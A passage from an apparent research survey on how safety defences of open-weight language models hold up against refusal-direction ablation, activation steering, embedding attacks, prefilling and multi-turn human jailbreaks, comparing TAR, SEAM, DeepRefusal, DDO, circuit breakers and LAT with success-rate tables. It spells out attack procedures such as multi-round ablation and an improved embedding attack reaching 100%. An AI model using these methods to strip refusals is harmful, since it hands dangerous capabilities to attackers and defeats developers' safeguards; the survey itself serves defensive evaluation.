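In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tried ablation on two safeguards designed against a different attack, fine-tuning a released model on harmful examples. TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) simulates this fine-tuning during training and teaches the model to keep refusing after it. SEAM trains the model so that any update that improves its harmful answers also damages its general abilities. Kuo and colleagues describe both as updates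 to the model's parameters and don't mention adapters, so the results may not carry over to LoRAs.

For each safeguarded model, they estimated a new direction in every layer from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. They then edited the weights of one layer at a time, at three strengths, which gave 96 edited versions of the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They counted the attack on a request as successful if a HarmBench classifier labeled the answer from any of the 96 versions harmful. The table gives the results on BeaverTails, HarmBench and AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful instructions.

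| Benchmark | Model | No attack | Ablation, any of 96 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Base | 13% | 85% |
| | SEAM | 2% | 73% |
| | TAR | 5% | 26% |
| AdvBench | Base | 5% | 97% |
| | SEAM | 0% | 96% |
| | TAR | 4% | 62% |
| HarmBench | Base | 7% | 97% |
| | SEAM | 1% | 93% |
| | TAR | 29% | 33% |

The attack raises SEAM's score on AdvBench from a perfect 0% to 96%. The base model, which had only its ordinary refusal training, goes from 5% to 97%. SEAM therefore adds 1 percentage point of protection against this attack on AdvBench. It adds 4 points on HarmBench and 12 on BeaverTails.

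Counting the best of 96 attempts favors the attacker and gives the judge 96 chances to mistake a harmless answer for a successful attack. Kuo and colleagues also repeated the attack with fewer attempts, choosing the edited versions either at random or by their success on separate validation requests.

| Benchmark | Safeguard | 1 random | 20 random | 1 selected | 10 selected | All 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
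| BeaverTails | SEAM | 4% | 39% | 58% | 70% | 73% |
| | TAR | 5% | 19% | 6% | 15% | 26% |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 4% | 49% | 84% | 96% | 96% |
| | TAR | 13% | 52% | 30% | 52% | 68% |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 5% | 56% | 8% | 93% | 93% |
| | TAR | 30% | 66% | 40% | 61% | 77% |

A random edit usually fails because the choice of layer matters a great deal. But one edit selected on other requests breaks SEAM on 84% of AdvBench, so repeated attempts and judging errors cannot explain most of that result. On HarmBench, the first selected edit did poorly but five selected edits reached 90%, so an attacker may need a few attempts. The base model has no matching small-budget results, so SEAM's added protection at those budgets is unknown.

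The TAR figures are less reliable because two of the paper's tables differ. For the full search, one gives success rates of 62% on AdvBench and 33% on HarmBench, while the other gives 68% and 77%. The 33% is hard to reconcile with the small-budget results, since trying 20 random versions should not succeed twice as often as trying all 96. Depending on which HarmBench figure is right, TAR lowers the attack's success rate by 64 points or by 20. In a further experiment with another judge and a held-out part of BeaverTails, ablation succeeded 83% of the time against TAR and 99% against the base model, so TAR's advantage on that benchmark shrank from 59 points to 16.

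TAR also reduced the model's MMLU score from 68.0 to 47.4, and a less capable model may give fewer answers that a judge counts as harmful. Ablation itself barely changed the base model's score, which fell from 68.0 to 67.0 when Kuo and colleagues applied a single selected edit.

The safeguards' effect varied widely among models of 1 to 2 billion parameters. On BeaverTails, SEAM lowered the success rate of ablation from 70% to 16% on a Qwen model, but only from 93% to 80% on a Gemma model. SEAM can therefore provide some protection against ablation, although it provided none on Llama-3.1-8B.

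### Training on ablated models

Ordinary refusal training never shows the model its own activations with the refusal direction missing. Some newer methods do this deliberately. Kuo and colleagues propose abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which repeatedly attacks the model during training:

1. Estimate a refusal direction in every layer from the current batch of harmful and harmless text.
2. Find the layer where removing that direction does most to make harmful answers more likely.
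3. Compute an update that makes those answers less likely in the ablated copy, and apply it to the original weights.
4. Add an ordinary training term for refusals, so that the unablated model also refuses.

To save time, they reselected the layer only every ten steps. On Gemma3-1B, 200 steps of ART reduced the success rate of ablation on BeaverTails from 93% to 49%, while refusals of harmless instructions rose from 0% to 11%. Adding ART to SEAM reduced the attack's success rate from 80% to 64% and raised needless refusals from 3% to 9%. Adding ART to TAR reduced the success rate from 76% to 55% and, unusually, also reduced needless refusals, from 13.5% to 5%. On Llama-3.1-8B, a longer run of ART reduced the success rate of ablation from 99% to 65%.

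ART is a fine-tuning method, and Kuo and colleagues again don't mention an adapter. They reran the whole attack after training, estimating directions from the new weights, so the attacker adjusted to the defended model. But each attempt still removed one direction from one layer, which is close to what ART trains the model to resist. They did not try removing several directions or design an attack specifically for ART.

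*DeepRefusal*, the method that Xie and colleagues propose, is a safety adapter, a rank-16 LoRA. Before training, they estimate one refusal direction on the original model and keep it fixed. During training, they ablate it at random:

h′ = h − Q·M·r(rᵀh)

Q is 1 with probability p for each layer, and M is 1 with probability p for each token within a layer; otherwise they are 0. With p = 0.5, the projection affects on average a quarter of the activations at each ablation site. The adapter has to learn to make the model refuse even when part of the usual signal is missing. Some training examples also begin with part of a harmful answer, and the model then has to switch to a refusal.

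The results were much better than for the plain refusal adapters. With the direction re-estimated on the defended checkpoint, ablation succeeded 0.2% of the time on Llama-3-8B, compared with 92.5% on the original model. On Gemma-7B, the success rate fell from 78.9% to 0.0%. Llama-2-7B was an exception: ablating the original direction succeeded 0.0% of the time, but ablating the re-estimated one succeeded 36.9% of the time. For Mistral-7B, Xie and colleagues report only a transferred direction, so its 0.0% is weak evidence about an adaptive attacker.

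They also tried directions built with Wollschläger and colleagues' methods. On the original Llama-3-8B, removing a perpendicular direction succeeded 90.6% of the time and removing an independent one succeeded 46.8% of the time, but neither attack ever succeeded against DeepRefusal. This is some evidence that the adapter did more than move refusal to the next available direction. But the test covers only one model, and there is no sign that the attack removed several of these directions together.

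More ablation during training made attacks less successful but increased needless refusals. In a separate series of runs on Llama-3-8B, the success rate against the re-estimated direction fell from 73.5% at p = 0.3 to 3.3% at p = 0.5 and 0.0% at p = 0.7. Needless refusals rose from 23.5% to 28.5% and then 40.5%. Xie and colleagues measured these refusals on 200 harmless prompts chosen because models tend to refuse them. They used the same test to compare DeepRefusal with plain refusal training in the main experiment.

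| Model | Needless refusals, plain adapter | Needless refusals, DeepRefusal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 39.5% | 29.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 51.0% | 21.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 33.0% | 8.5% |
| Gemma-7B | 20.0% | 30.5% |

DeepRefusal usually gave fewer needless refusals than the plain adapter. Without figures for the original chat models, it is unclear how many of these refusals the adapters caused.

The training recipe is fragile, as two variants on Llama-3-8B show. The re-estimated attack still succeeded 77.4% of the time when training ablated a different direction in each layer, and 75.8% of the time when the direction was recomputed during training. Xie and colleagues found that recomputed directions were unstable and often failed to control refusal, so the model may have spent much of its training learning to withstand the loss of irrelevant directions. Their final tests re-estimated the direction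 on the trained model but did not estimate a second direction after removing the first.

### Misleading the attacker's measurement

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, leave the model's refusal mechanism in place and try to make the attacker measure the wrong direction. Their defence, DDO, is a direct edit to a few MLP neurons and not an adapter. In its basic form it alters one neuron in each of several layers. The edited neuron reads the component of its input along the refusal direction, a = rᵀx, and writes

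s·β·a²·σ(βa)·u

to the residual stream. Here u is a decoy direction at right angles to r, s and β are constants, and σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Because of the square, prompts with a large refusal signal produce a far larger decoy than others do.

With s = β = 1, a harmful prompt with a = 4 produces a decoy of 15.7, while a harmless one with a = 0.5 produces a decoy of 0.16. The attacker measures a gap of 3.5 along r and about 15.6 along u, and so estimates the direction as 0.22r + 0.98u. Ablating this direction closes the average gap at the point of measurement, as it always does. But once ablation has removed the decoy from the early layers, the activations in later layers no longer resemble those the attacker measured. If a later layer writes 4r again, projecting out a direction that is mostly u removes less than 5% of it, and the model can still refuse.

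Muhamed and colleagues prove a general version of this point. For an attacker who removes one direction, its overlap with the true refusal directions is at most

(refusal part of the other signals) / (decoy strength − total strength of the other signals)

as long as the decoy is stronger than everything else combined and is perpendicular to the true refusal directions. In the example the bound is 3.5 / (15.6 − 3.5) = 0.29, and the actual overlap is 0.22. The bound applies to a fixed measurement and gives no guarantee if the attacker measures again after removing the decoy.

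Muhamed and colleagues also tried simpler edits, which failed when the attacker re-estimated the refusal direction. One added a decoy in proportion to the refusal signal, and ablation then succeeded 92% of the time on Llama-3-8B. Another rotated the refusal direction by 60 degrees, and ablation succeeded 68% of the time. A third used a learned rank-16 update to send harmful activations towards random targets, and ablation succeeded 86% of the time. Each edit moved the linear difference between harmful and harmless prompts but did not remove it, so the attacker could find it again. The third edit is the closest to a LoRA, although they built it as a weight edit.

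On Llama-3-8B, DDO reduced the success rate of ablation with one round of measurement from 85.1% to 1.8%. Full or partial refusals rose slightly, from 5.2% to 8.4%, on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. An extra edit that removes a direction associated with needless refusals lowered this to 0.8%. On Mistral-7B, DDO reduced harmful answers to plain requests from 40.6% to 5.7%. However, refusals of harmful requests, measured separately by counting stock refusal phrases, also fell, from 58% to 18%. The model may have been giving many answers that neither refused nor helped.

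Muhamed and colleagues trained several rival defences as LoRAs on five other models and merged them for testing. Their results are among the few direct measurements of merged safety deltas under ablation. RepBend pushes the activations for harmful requests away from their usual positions. ReFAT, like DeepRefusal, ablates refusal directions during training, but keeps re-estimating them. The table shows average attack success rates when the attacker estimates the directions once on the defended checkpoint.

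| Model | Original | Circuit breakers, merged LoRA | RepBend, merged LoRA | ReFAT, merged LoRA | DDO, weight edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-1.5-9B | 84.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.7% | 77.6% | 24.8% | 8.4% | 8.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 66.5% | 65.0% | 5.5% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 86.3% | 35.2% | 81.0% | 57.6% | 0.0% |
| GLM-4-9B | 87.0% | 6.5% | 13.3% | 52.9% | 2.0% |

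The same kind of adapter can block the attack on one model and do almost nothing on another. Circuit breakers lowered the attack's success rate by 85 points on Yi and by 1.5 on Gemma. The comparison favours the LoRAs in one respect, because Muhamed and colleagues kept the training configuration with the lowest success rate under ablation. But they tried only a handful of configurations for each method, and a method's inventors might have tuned it better. Some of the low success rates also came with a large loss of helpfulness. With latent adversarial training, a fourth method trained as a LoRA, the attack's success rate on Qwen3 was 0.0%, but the model gave no full answers to XSTest's harmless prompts.

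Muhamed and colleagues then built a stronger attack on Llama-3-8B. The attacker ablates the first set of directions, measures a new set with that ablation active, ablates that set too, and repeats this for up to eight rounds. An attacker can stop at any round, so the relevant result is the highest success rate across rounds. The version of DDO in this test used several kinds of decoy, and the defences it was compared with were publicly released checkpoints.

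| Defence | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 7 | Highest of 8 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 47% | 63% | 69% | 73% |
| RepBend | 4% | 21% | 43% | 58% | 58% |
| ReFAT | 3% | 1% | 5% | 60% | 60% |
| DDO | 0% | 28% | 65% | 49% | 65% |
| Circuit breakers | 0% | 75% | 69% | 63% | 75% |

After one round of the attack, every defence appears to remove nearly all the risk. In the attacker's best round, RepBend adds 15 points of protection, ReFAT adds 13 and DDO adds 8, while circuit breakers add none. A differently tuned version of DDO also reached 75%. The whole attack takes 15 to 20 minutes on one GPU.

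The extra rounds reduce the quality of the attacked model. On MT-Bench, which grades conversation from 1 to 10, DDO's model scored 7.67 before the attack and 6.17 after the round that left it least safe. The undefended model was least safe after the first round, when it still scored 7.47. ReFAT's model scored only 3.46 when ablation succeeded most often, so some of the answers counted in its 60% success rate may be poor. The success rates alone therefore understate how much these defences hinder an attacker who wants a capable model.

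A defence can also hold against one form of ablation and fail against another. Muhamed and colleagues ran 200 trials on Llama-3-8B with an automated tool that searches for effective weight edits. The best edit succeeded 88.7% of the time on the undefended model, 85.3% with ReFAT, 18.0% with basic DDO and 1.3% with RepBend. Ordinary ablation had succeeded only 4.4% of the time against ReFAT. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that RepBend does well because gradient training spreads refusal across many weights, although ReFAT also uses gradient training and did badly.

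None of these tests let the attacker fine-tune the model or use the checkpoint from before DDO. That limit is reasonable only if the checkpoint stays private.

*INSEP* (2026) extends the idea of spoiling the measurement by making harmful and harmless activations harder to separate along the difference-in-means direction. If the averages nearly coincide, the attacker has little to estimate, and refusal has to depend on structure that a single projection does not remove. Its evaluation compares seven defences on eight base models under five attacks, four of which are forms of ablation. According to *INSEP*, evaluations of earlier defences used at most one ablation-type attack each, but Muhamed and colleagues had already used three.

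## Steering activations and optimising embeddings: the case of circuit breakers

Ablation removes an activation's component along one direction. Activation steering adds a chosen vector to every activation, so its effect depends on the vector's strength as well as its direction. An embedding attack optimises the vectors that enter the first layer, without modifying the model's internals. Researchers have tried both steering and embedding attacks on circuit breakers, a defence trained through LoRA, and later groups have used stronger attacks than its inventors did.

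### Steering compared with ablation

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, write steering as

x′ = x + αv

Here x is a token's residual stream at one layer, v is a vector of length 1, and α is the strength (not the α that scales a LoRA). The attacker adds αv to x at every ordinary token of the prompt and the answer.

The two-dimensional example used for ablation shows how steering differs from it. The refusal direction was r = (0.6, 0.8), and the average component along it was 6.4 for harmful prompts and 1.4 for harmless ones. Ablation sets both averages to 0. Steering by −5r lowers the harmful average to 1.4, the usual level for harmless prompts, and the harmless average to −3.6. The two averages are still 5 apart, but harmful prompts no longer reach the level that triggers refusal.

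Suppose a safety adapter adds another 5 along r on harmful prompts, which raises their average to 11.4. Ablation still reduces it to 0, but steering by −5r only brings it back to 6.4, the undefended model's average, so the attacker has to double the strength. Very strong steering makes the text incoherent. Korznikov and colleagues found that compliance with harmful requests rose with strength and then fell, partly because their judge counted nonsense as safe. An adapter that is useless against ablation could therefore still give some protection against steering. To measure that protection fairly, an evaluator has to retune α on the defended checkpoint.

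Steering can also keep a LoRA from triggering. A rank-one adapter adds b(aᵀx) to a layer's output, where x is the layer's input. If the attacker adds a steering vector αv to x, the adapter adds b(aᵀx + α·aᵀv), and choosing v to point away from the vector a can reduce the bracketed sum to zero.

### Harmless vectors that weaken refusal

Korznikov and colleagues steered ordinary chat models of 3 to 70 billion parameters with random vectors, rather than vectors aimed at refusal, and measured compliance on 100 harmful requests. According to the conference version of *The Rogue Scalpel*, a random vector raised compliance from 0% to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model. Random vectors are nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction in a model's activations, so they barely change the activations along it. They seem to disturb the computation more generally. A vector that worked on one request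 also tended to fail on others, which would be odd if all the vectors acted on one shared direction.

An attacker can combine such vectors. Korznikov and colleagues averaged 20 random vectors that had each worked on the same harmful request, then tried the average on 99 other requests. On Falcon3-7B, compliance rose from 5.7% with ordinary random vectors to 63.4%. On Llama3-70B it roughly doubled, to 50.4%, but on Qwen2.5-32B the average did worse than ordinary random vectors. These figures come from the paper's first version and may be too high, since the revised version roughly halved the estimates for single random vectors.

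Vectors chosen for a legitimate purpose carry a similar risk. Li, Fastowski and colleagues audited six models and found that steering one 14-billion-parameter Qwen model towards "self-awareness" raised its attack success rate from 4% to 42%. Adding simple jailbreak prompts raised it to 80%. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports the same kind of damage from vectors that make a model more compliant or have it answer in JSON, a structured data format. These vectors made the model less likely to open with the usual words of a refusal. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) shows that some of the damage is avoidable. Removing a safety-degrading component from a sycophancy vector cut the average rise in attack success from 10.6 to 4.7 percentage points and kept the vector's intended effect. This helps operators who steer in good faith but does not stop attackers,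 who would leave the component in.

Steering normally requires the model's weights, but some providers offer it as a service. Korznikov and colleagues used one such service to strengthen a feature labelled "brand identity" in Llama-3.1-8B, and the model complied with harmful requests at the service's default settings. Attackers may not need to run the model themselves, since *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (2026) shows that they can poison the shared datasets other people use to compute steering vectors.

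### Optimising the input vectors

A language model first converts each token into a vector, its embedding, by looking it up in a fixed table. An embedding attack appends extra vectors to those of the request and adjusts them freely. If A is the matrix of extra vectors, the attacker minimises

L(A) = −log P(target | request, A)

where the target is usually an opening that agrees to help. GCG, the search method for text suffixes, minimises the same loss but has to choose among whole tokens. The rows of A need not match any token, so the attacker can follow the gradient directly.

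Every text suffix corresponds to one A. The best embedding attack is therefore at least as strong as the best suffix of the same length, although a poor search may not find it. The best suffix may be weaker, because the optimised vectors usually don't correspond to any text.

The attacker needs gradients and a way to feed vectors directly into the model, which in practice requires access to the weights. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, call this attack unrealistically strong for judging proprietary models and consider it relevant mainly to open ones. They also recommend it as a sanity check. If a defence seems to withstand an attacker who can choose any input vectors, the most likely explanation is that the attack was weak.

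### How circuit breakers work

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) set out to disrupt the activations that produce a harmful answer, instead of only training the model to refuse. Their method, representation rerouting, trains a LoRA with two losses and keeps a frozen copy of the original model for comparison.

The rerouting loss applies to harmful text. If h is the original model's activation and h_cb is the activation with the adapter, the loss is

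L_reroute = max(0, cos(h, h_cb))

Suppose a piece of harmful text gives h = (3, 4). An adapted activation of (5, 0) has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with h, which is also the loss. Moving the activation to (4, −3), which is perpendicular to h, reduces the loss to 0. Turning it further, towards the opposite direction to h, doesn't lower the loss because the loss is the maximum of the similarity and 0. Later layers then receive an activation quite unlike the one required to continue the answer, and the model often produces gibberish.

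The retain loss applies to text on which the model should behave as before. It is the distance between the two activations:

L_retain = ‖h − h_cb‖

Training minimises a weighted sum. At step t of T it is

c(1 − t/2T)·L_reroute + c(t/2T)·L_retain

where c is a constant. At the start all the weight is on rerouting, and by the end the two losses count equally. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model and the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, Zou and colleagues applied the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20 and added LoRA matrices to all the linear parts of layers 0 to 20. Training took 150 steps, or 20 minutes on one GPU. They chose LoRA over direct changes to the weights because it was more stable and preserved the model's other behaviour better.

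Llama-3 already refuses most harmful requests, so its activations during a refusal cannot serve as examples of harmful output. Zou and colleagues therefore removed the requests from some of their harmful examples and kept only the answers. Their retain set contained ordinary conversations, harmless prompts that sound harmful and, for Llama-3, extra refusals.

Unlike a plain refusal LoRA, the resulting adapter leaves the model's existing refusals in place and is meant to act when they fail. Results for circuit breakers may therefore not carry over to adapters trained only to refuse.

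### The original results

Zou and colleagues tested the models on HarmBench. The table shows attack success rates for the chat models with and without circuit breakers. The last row averages all ten conditions they tried, including the one with no attack.

| Attack | Llama-3-8B, original | Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers | Mistral-7B, original | Mistral-7B, circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4% | 1.2% | 57.8% | 4.9% |
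| GCG suffix | 44.5% | 2.5% | 88.7% | 11.2% |
| Prefilling | 84.9% | 3.3% | 95.0% | 4.9% |
| Embedding attack | 80.4% | 9.6% | 92.1% | 15.7% |
| Steering | 91.2% | 8.7% | 73.7% | 6.2% |
| Average of ten | 38.1% | 3.8% | 76.7% | 9.8% |

The defence reduced ability only slightly. Llama-3's score on MT-Bench, the conversation test, fell from 8.05 to 8.00. The defence also generalised better than training against one known attack. When a Mistral model was trained against GCG, GCG succeeded 7.8% of the time, slightly less often than with circuit breakers, but prefilling and embedding attacks each succeeded more than 46% of the time.

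A related test used a model that accepts images as input. An attacker can change pixel values by tiny amounts, much as an embedding attack changes input vectors, and anyone who can upload an image can submit the result. When these changes were optimised on the model itself, the attack succeeded 91.0% of the time on the original model and 14.3% of the time with circuit breakers. This attack is a more realistic threat than an unrestricted embedding attack, but the attacker still needed the weights to compute the changes.

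The steering row reports a direct test of additive steering on a LoRA-trained defence. Zou and colleagues took the differences between activations on paired harmful and harmless prompts, found the main direction of those differences in each layer, and added it to the outputs of ten layers. Under this attack, the adapter added 82.5 percentage points of protection on Llama-3 and 67.5 on Mistral.

That is a large effect, but the attack may have been too weak. Zou and colleagues give one steering strength for each model family, which suggests that they did not retune it for the defended versions. They also observed that the norm of the activations often increased greatly once the circuit breakers had triggered, and a steering vector of fixed norm has less influence on a larger activation. Other attacks on the model's internals have since been more effective. Under Muhamed and colleagues' repeated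 ablation, circuit breakers had no advantage over the undefended model.

The training data also limited the protection. When Zou and colleagues trained separate versions on single categories of harm, each worked best on its own category, and broad categories such as illegal activities generalised better than narrow ones such as cybercrime. The adapter seems to detect activations similar to those it was trained to reroute, so an attacker might succeed by making the model produce harmful text through different activations.

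### A better-run embedding attack

Schwinn and Geisler doubted the embedding results because embedding attacks with no limit on the input vectors normally succeed every time. They reused Zou and colleagues' code, judge and published models, and made three changes to the attack, without tuning them.

First, they replaced the optimiser. The original used plain gradient descent, which was very sensitive to step size. The replacement used only the sign of each gradient entry, so the gradient's size no longer mattered. They also started the search from a meaningful instruction instead of a row of identical letters. From the letters, the model often produced the target opening and then more of the same letters, which the judge rightly counted as harmless. These two changes raised the success rate from 9.6% to 51.7% on Llama-3 and from 15.7% to 57.2% on Mistral.

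The third change was to generate an answer every few steps of the search, up to 20 per request, and count the attack as successful if any answer was harmful. The attack success rate then reached 100% on both models.

Much of that last increase could come from the number of attempts, since 20 independent attempts with a 15% chance each would succeed at least once 96% of the time. But an attacker running the model at home can easily generate 20 answers and keep the best one. Judging errors do not explain the result. Schwinn and Geisler checked 20 answers by hand and found one that the judge had wrongly called harmful, though other answers to the same request were harmful. Of 20 answers judged harmless, three were harmful.

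The same attack also reached 100% on three ordinary models, Llama-2-7B-chat, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. Circuit breakers add no protection at this budget, since no original model could score higher than 100%. The adapter may still help at a budget of one answer, where the improved attack succeeded 51.7% of the time on the defended Llama-3, but we can't tell how much without a matching figure for the original model.

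### Other target phrases and harmless prompts

In their optimised attacks, Zou and colleagues always tried to make the model begin by agreeing to help. Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, tried other openings, such as the first item of a numbered list, and found the model moderately vulnerable. This finding rests on a single request, for which they searched for an opening that worked, so it shows that the weakness exists but not how common it is.

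They had more success with a method that chooses the words of a prompt by their effect on the model's internal activations. The attacker needs the weights to find the prompt, but the finished prompt is ordinary, fluent text, and it broke the model easily. This result matters more for closed models than the embedding result, because an attacker could try such a prompt through any chat window.

Thompson and Sklar also measured how often circuit breakers make a model refuse harmless requests. On OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the refusal rate rose from 4% to 38.5%. Zou and colleagues had reported a much smaller rise, from 2.2% to 6.2%, on 500 real conversations from a dataset called WildChat. The two results are compatible because every OR-Bench prompt touches on a sensitive subject, while most real conversations don't. Circuit breakers would therefore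 make an assistant for general use only slightly less useful, but they might make one for nurses or security staff much less useful.

The higher refusal rate also makes the original results harder to interpret. Attack success may have fallen partly because the model reacts to sensitive subjects in general, and a developer could get some of the same effect by making any model more cautious.

Another reported drawback of circuit breakers, a loss of fluency, is less serious than it looks. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) retrained circuit breakers on four models and found that fluency fell close to zero on all but Llama-3.1-8B. But they graded the fluency of answers to harmful requests, where circuit breakers are supposed to produce gibberish.

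### Conversations instead of single prompts

Each of Zou and colleagues' attacks on chat models used a single prompt. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) hired experienced testers to hold conversations with four defended versions of Llama-3-8B. The testers saw only the text of the answers and could not prefill them. Each tester had 30 minutes per request, and up to three testers could try the same request. An attack counted as a success only if a human reviewer and then GPT-4o approved it.

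The table compares them with six automated attacks on the same 240 HarmBench requests. In the automated figure, a request counts as broken if any of the six attacks succeeded. LAT (latent adversarial training) trains the model while its activations are disturbed. DeRTa trains the model to switch to a refusal partway through a harmful answer. Cygnet is a closed model that combines circuit breakers with other methods. Its automated figure is not directly comparable because it comes from Zou and colleagues' own tests.

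| Defence | Any of six automated attacks | Human conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DeRTa | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| Cygnet | 0.0% | 70.4% |

The open circuit-breaker model held up best against human attackers, failing 51.7% of the time (the match with Schwinn and Geisler's intermediate result is a coincidence). The other three defences all failed more than 70% of the time. Cygnet did worse than the open model against human attackers despite its perfect automated score, so the automated scores did not rank the two correctly.

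Li, Han and colleagues warn against using the columns to compare human testers directly with automated attacks. The testers had several turns and could change the randomness of the model's answers, while two of the automated attacks had access to its weights. The comparison also lacks a row for Llama-3-8B without an added defence, so it doesn't show how much circuit breakers protect against human testers. If the testers could break the undefended model 90% of the time, circuit breakers would add almost 40 points of protection, but if they could break it 55% of the time, circuit breakers would add almost none.

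The study supports part of the original claim. In these independent runs, GCG succeeded against circuit breakers 2.9% of the time, close to Zou and colleagues' 2.5%, and no other automated attack exceeded 5.4%. These attacks ran at their standard settings, so someone who copies a published attack without adapting it will usually fail. The people who succeeded needed an average of 13.9 minutes per request. Attackers who adapt their methods will do better, and Nasr and colleagues later reached a 100% success rate against circuit breakers with an adaptive attack.

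Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, tested the Crescendo attack on Llama-3-8B with and without circuit breakers. Crescendo begins with innocent questions and moves gradually towards the harmful one, building on the model's answers. The researchers automated it with a second language model and ran it up to 20 times on each of ten harmful goals. It succeeded 64.2% of the time on the original model and 54.2% of the time on the model with circuit breakers.

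The adapter therefore added 10 points of protection, compared with an average of about 34 in Zou and colleagues' results. With at most 200 attempts on each model, the margin of error on the 10-point difference is also about 10 points. The benefit varied by goal. The success rate fell from 55.6% to 7.1% on one goal, but it changed by less than 10 points on six of the ten, and rose on one of those six. The scores that a language model gave the attacks did not always match the researchers' judgements of what counted as a success.

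To find out why the adapter misses these conversations, Bullwinkel and colleagues examined five successful manual attacks. They trained a small classifier to distinguish activations on the circuit breakers' harmful training text from those on the harmless retain text. It was more than 99% accurate on held-out examples. They then applied it to the final, harmful answer of each conversation, keeping the answer's wording fixed and varying only how much of the preceding conversation was included.

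The classifier labelled fewer of the answer's tokens harmful when more of the conversation was included. The largest drop usually came from adding just one earlier exchange. Replacing the whole conversation with a direct request for the same content sharply raised the share labelled harmful. So the activations depend on how the conversation reached the answer as well as on what the answer contains.

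Through its two training losses, the adapter learned to reroute activations like those in its harmful examples and to preserve activations like those in its retain set. This suggests that if a gradual conversation keeps the activations close to those in the retain set, the adapter will preserve them.

The number of turns seems to matter less than the context they provide. Bullwinkel and colleagues pasted each conversation into a single prompt and got nearly identical results. Multi-turn training examples might therefore help only if they cover many ways of making a harmful answer look ordinary. The evidence comes from only five conversations and one model family, and the classifier may respond to some other difference between short training examples and long conversations.

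### Training under disturbed activations

Latent adversarial training prepares a model for attacks on its internals by simulating them. Split the network into early layers f and later layers g. For each training input x with desired answer y, the method finds the disturbance δ that does the most damage between the two parts, then updates the weights θ to give the right answer anyway:

min over θ of Σ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of Loss(g(f(x) + δ), y)

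The inner step amounts to steering with a new vector for every example. The limit ε keeps the disturbance small enough for the model to learn from, but it also means that training does not directly prepare the model for a stronger vector. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2024) presents a targeted version, in which δ pushes the model towards a specific harmful behaviour. This version produced the LAT model that human testers broke 75.4% of the time.

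Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, trained one adapter for Llama-2-7B-chat with the untargeted version of latent adversarial training and another with perturbations to the input embeddings instead. They tested both by ablating the refusal direction, not by additive steering. The table shows the share of 520 harmful requests that each model still refused after ablation, so higher is safer. The columns show which model the refusal direction came from.

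| Model attacked | Direction from the original model | Direction from the attacked model | Direction from the LAT model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 20.4% | 20.4% | 10.8% |
| With embedding-trained adapter | 24.0% | 38.1% | 13.7% |
| With LAT adapter | 25.8% | 16.9% | 16.9% |

Abbas and colleagues conclude that LAT makes a model more vulnerable to attacks that use a direction estimated from its own activations. LAT concentrated refusal in fewer directions, although they had expected the disturbances to spread it over more. The two main directions of difference between harmful and harmless prompts accounted for about 74% of the variation in the LAT model and 54% in the original, so a single estimated vector captured refusal better in the LAT model.

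However, the difference between 16.9% and 20.4% is within the margin of error, and an attacker does not have to use the direction measured on the model being attacked. The LAT model's direction was the most effective against all three models. When an attacker uses it, the original model still refuses 10.8% of requests, and the LAT adapter raises that only to 16.9%. The embedding-trained adapter looks strong only when the attacker uses that model's own direction. Because the code for LAT is public, an attacker could train a LAT adapter just to obtain a better direction.

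Two later methods also train on activations. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, search for directions in which a small change to the activations makes the model stop refusing, then fine-tune the model while perturbing its most fragile layers. This made the model more robust to steering on a held-out part of their own benchmark. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) tested its defence against an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. The attacker succeeded nearly 100% of the time on every undefended model and almost never on three of the defended ones. Training on activations can therefore protect substantially against at least one adaptive attacker.

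No published test appears to cover additive steering against a plain refusal LoRA. The nearest result is the 8.7% that Zou and colleagues measured on their own circuit-breaker adapter. An independent test would need to recompute the steering vector on the defended checkpoint, try a range of strengths, and check that the answers it counts as harmful still make sense.

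## Prefilling the model's answer

Prefilling requires control over the first words of the model's answer, but no gradients, training or access to the model's activations. It exploits the tendency of safety-trained models to refuse at the very start of an answer, and an adapter trained only on refusals is likely to have the same weakness.

### Shallow alignment

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token's probability depends on the request and on the answer so far. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured how much safety training changes these probabilities at each position. They paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers, then compared the predictions of a chat model with those of the base model behind it. Their measure at position k is the KL divergence

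D(k) = Σ P_chat(v | x, y_<k) · log[P_chat(v | x, y_<k) / P_base(v | x, y_<k)]

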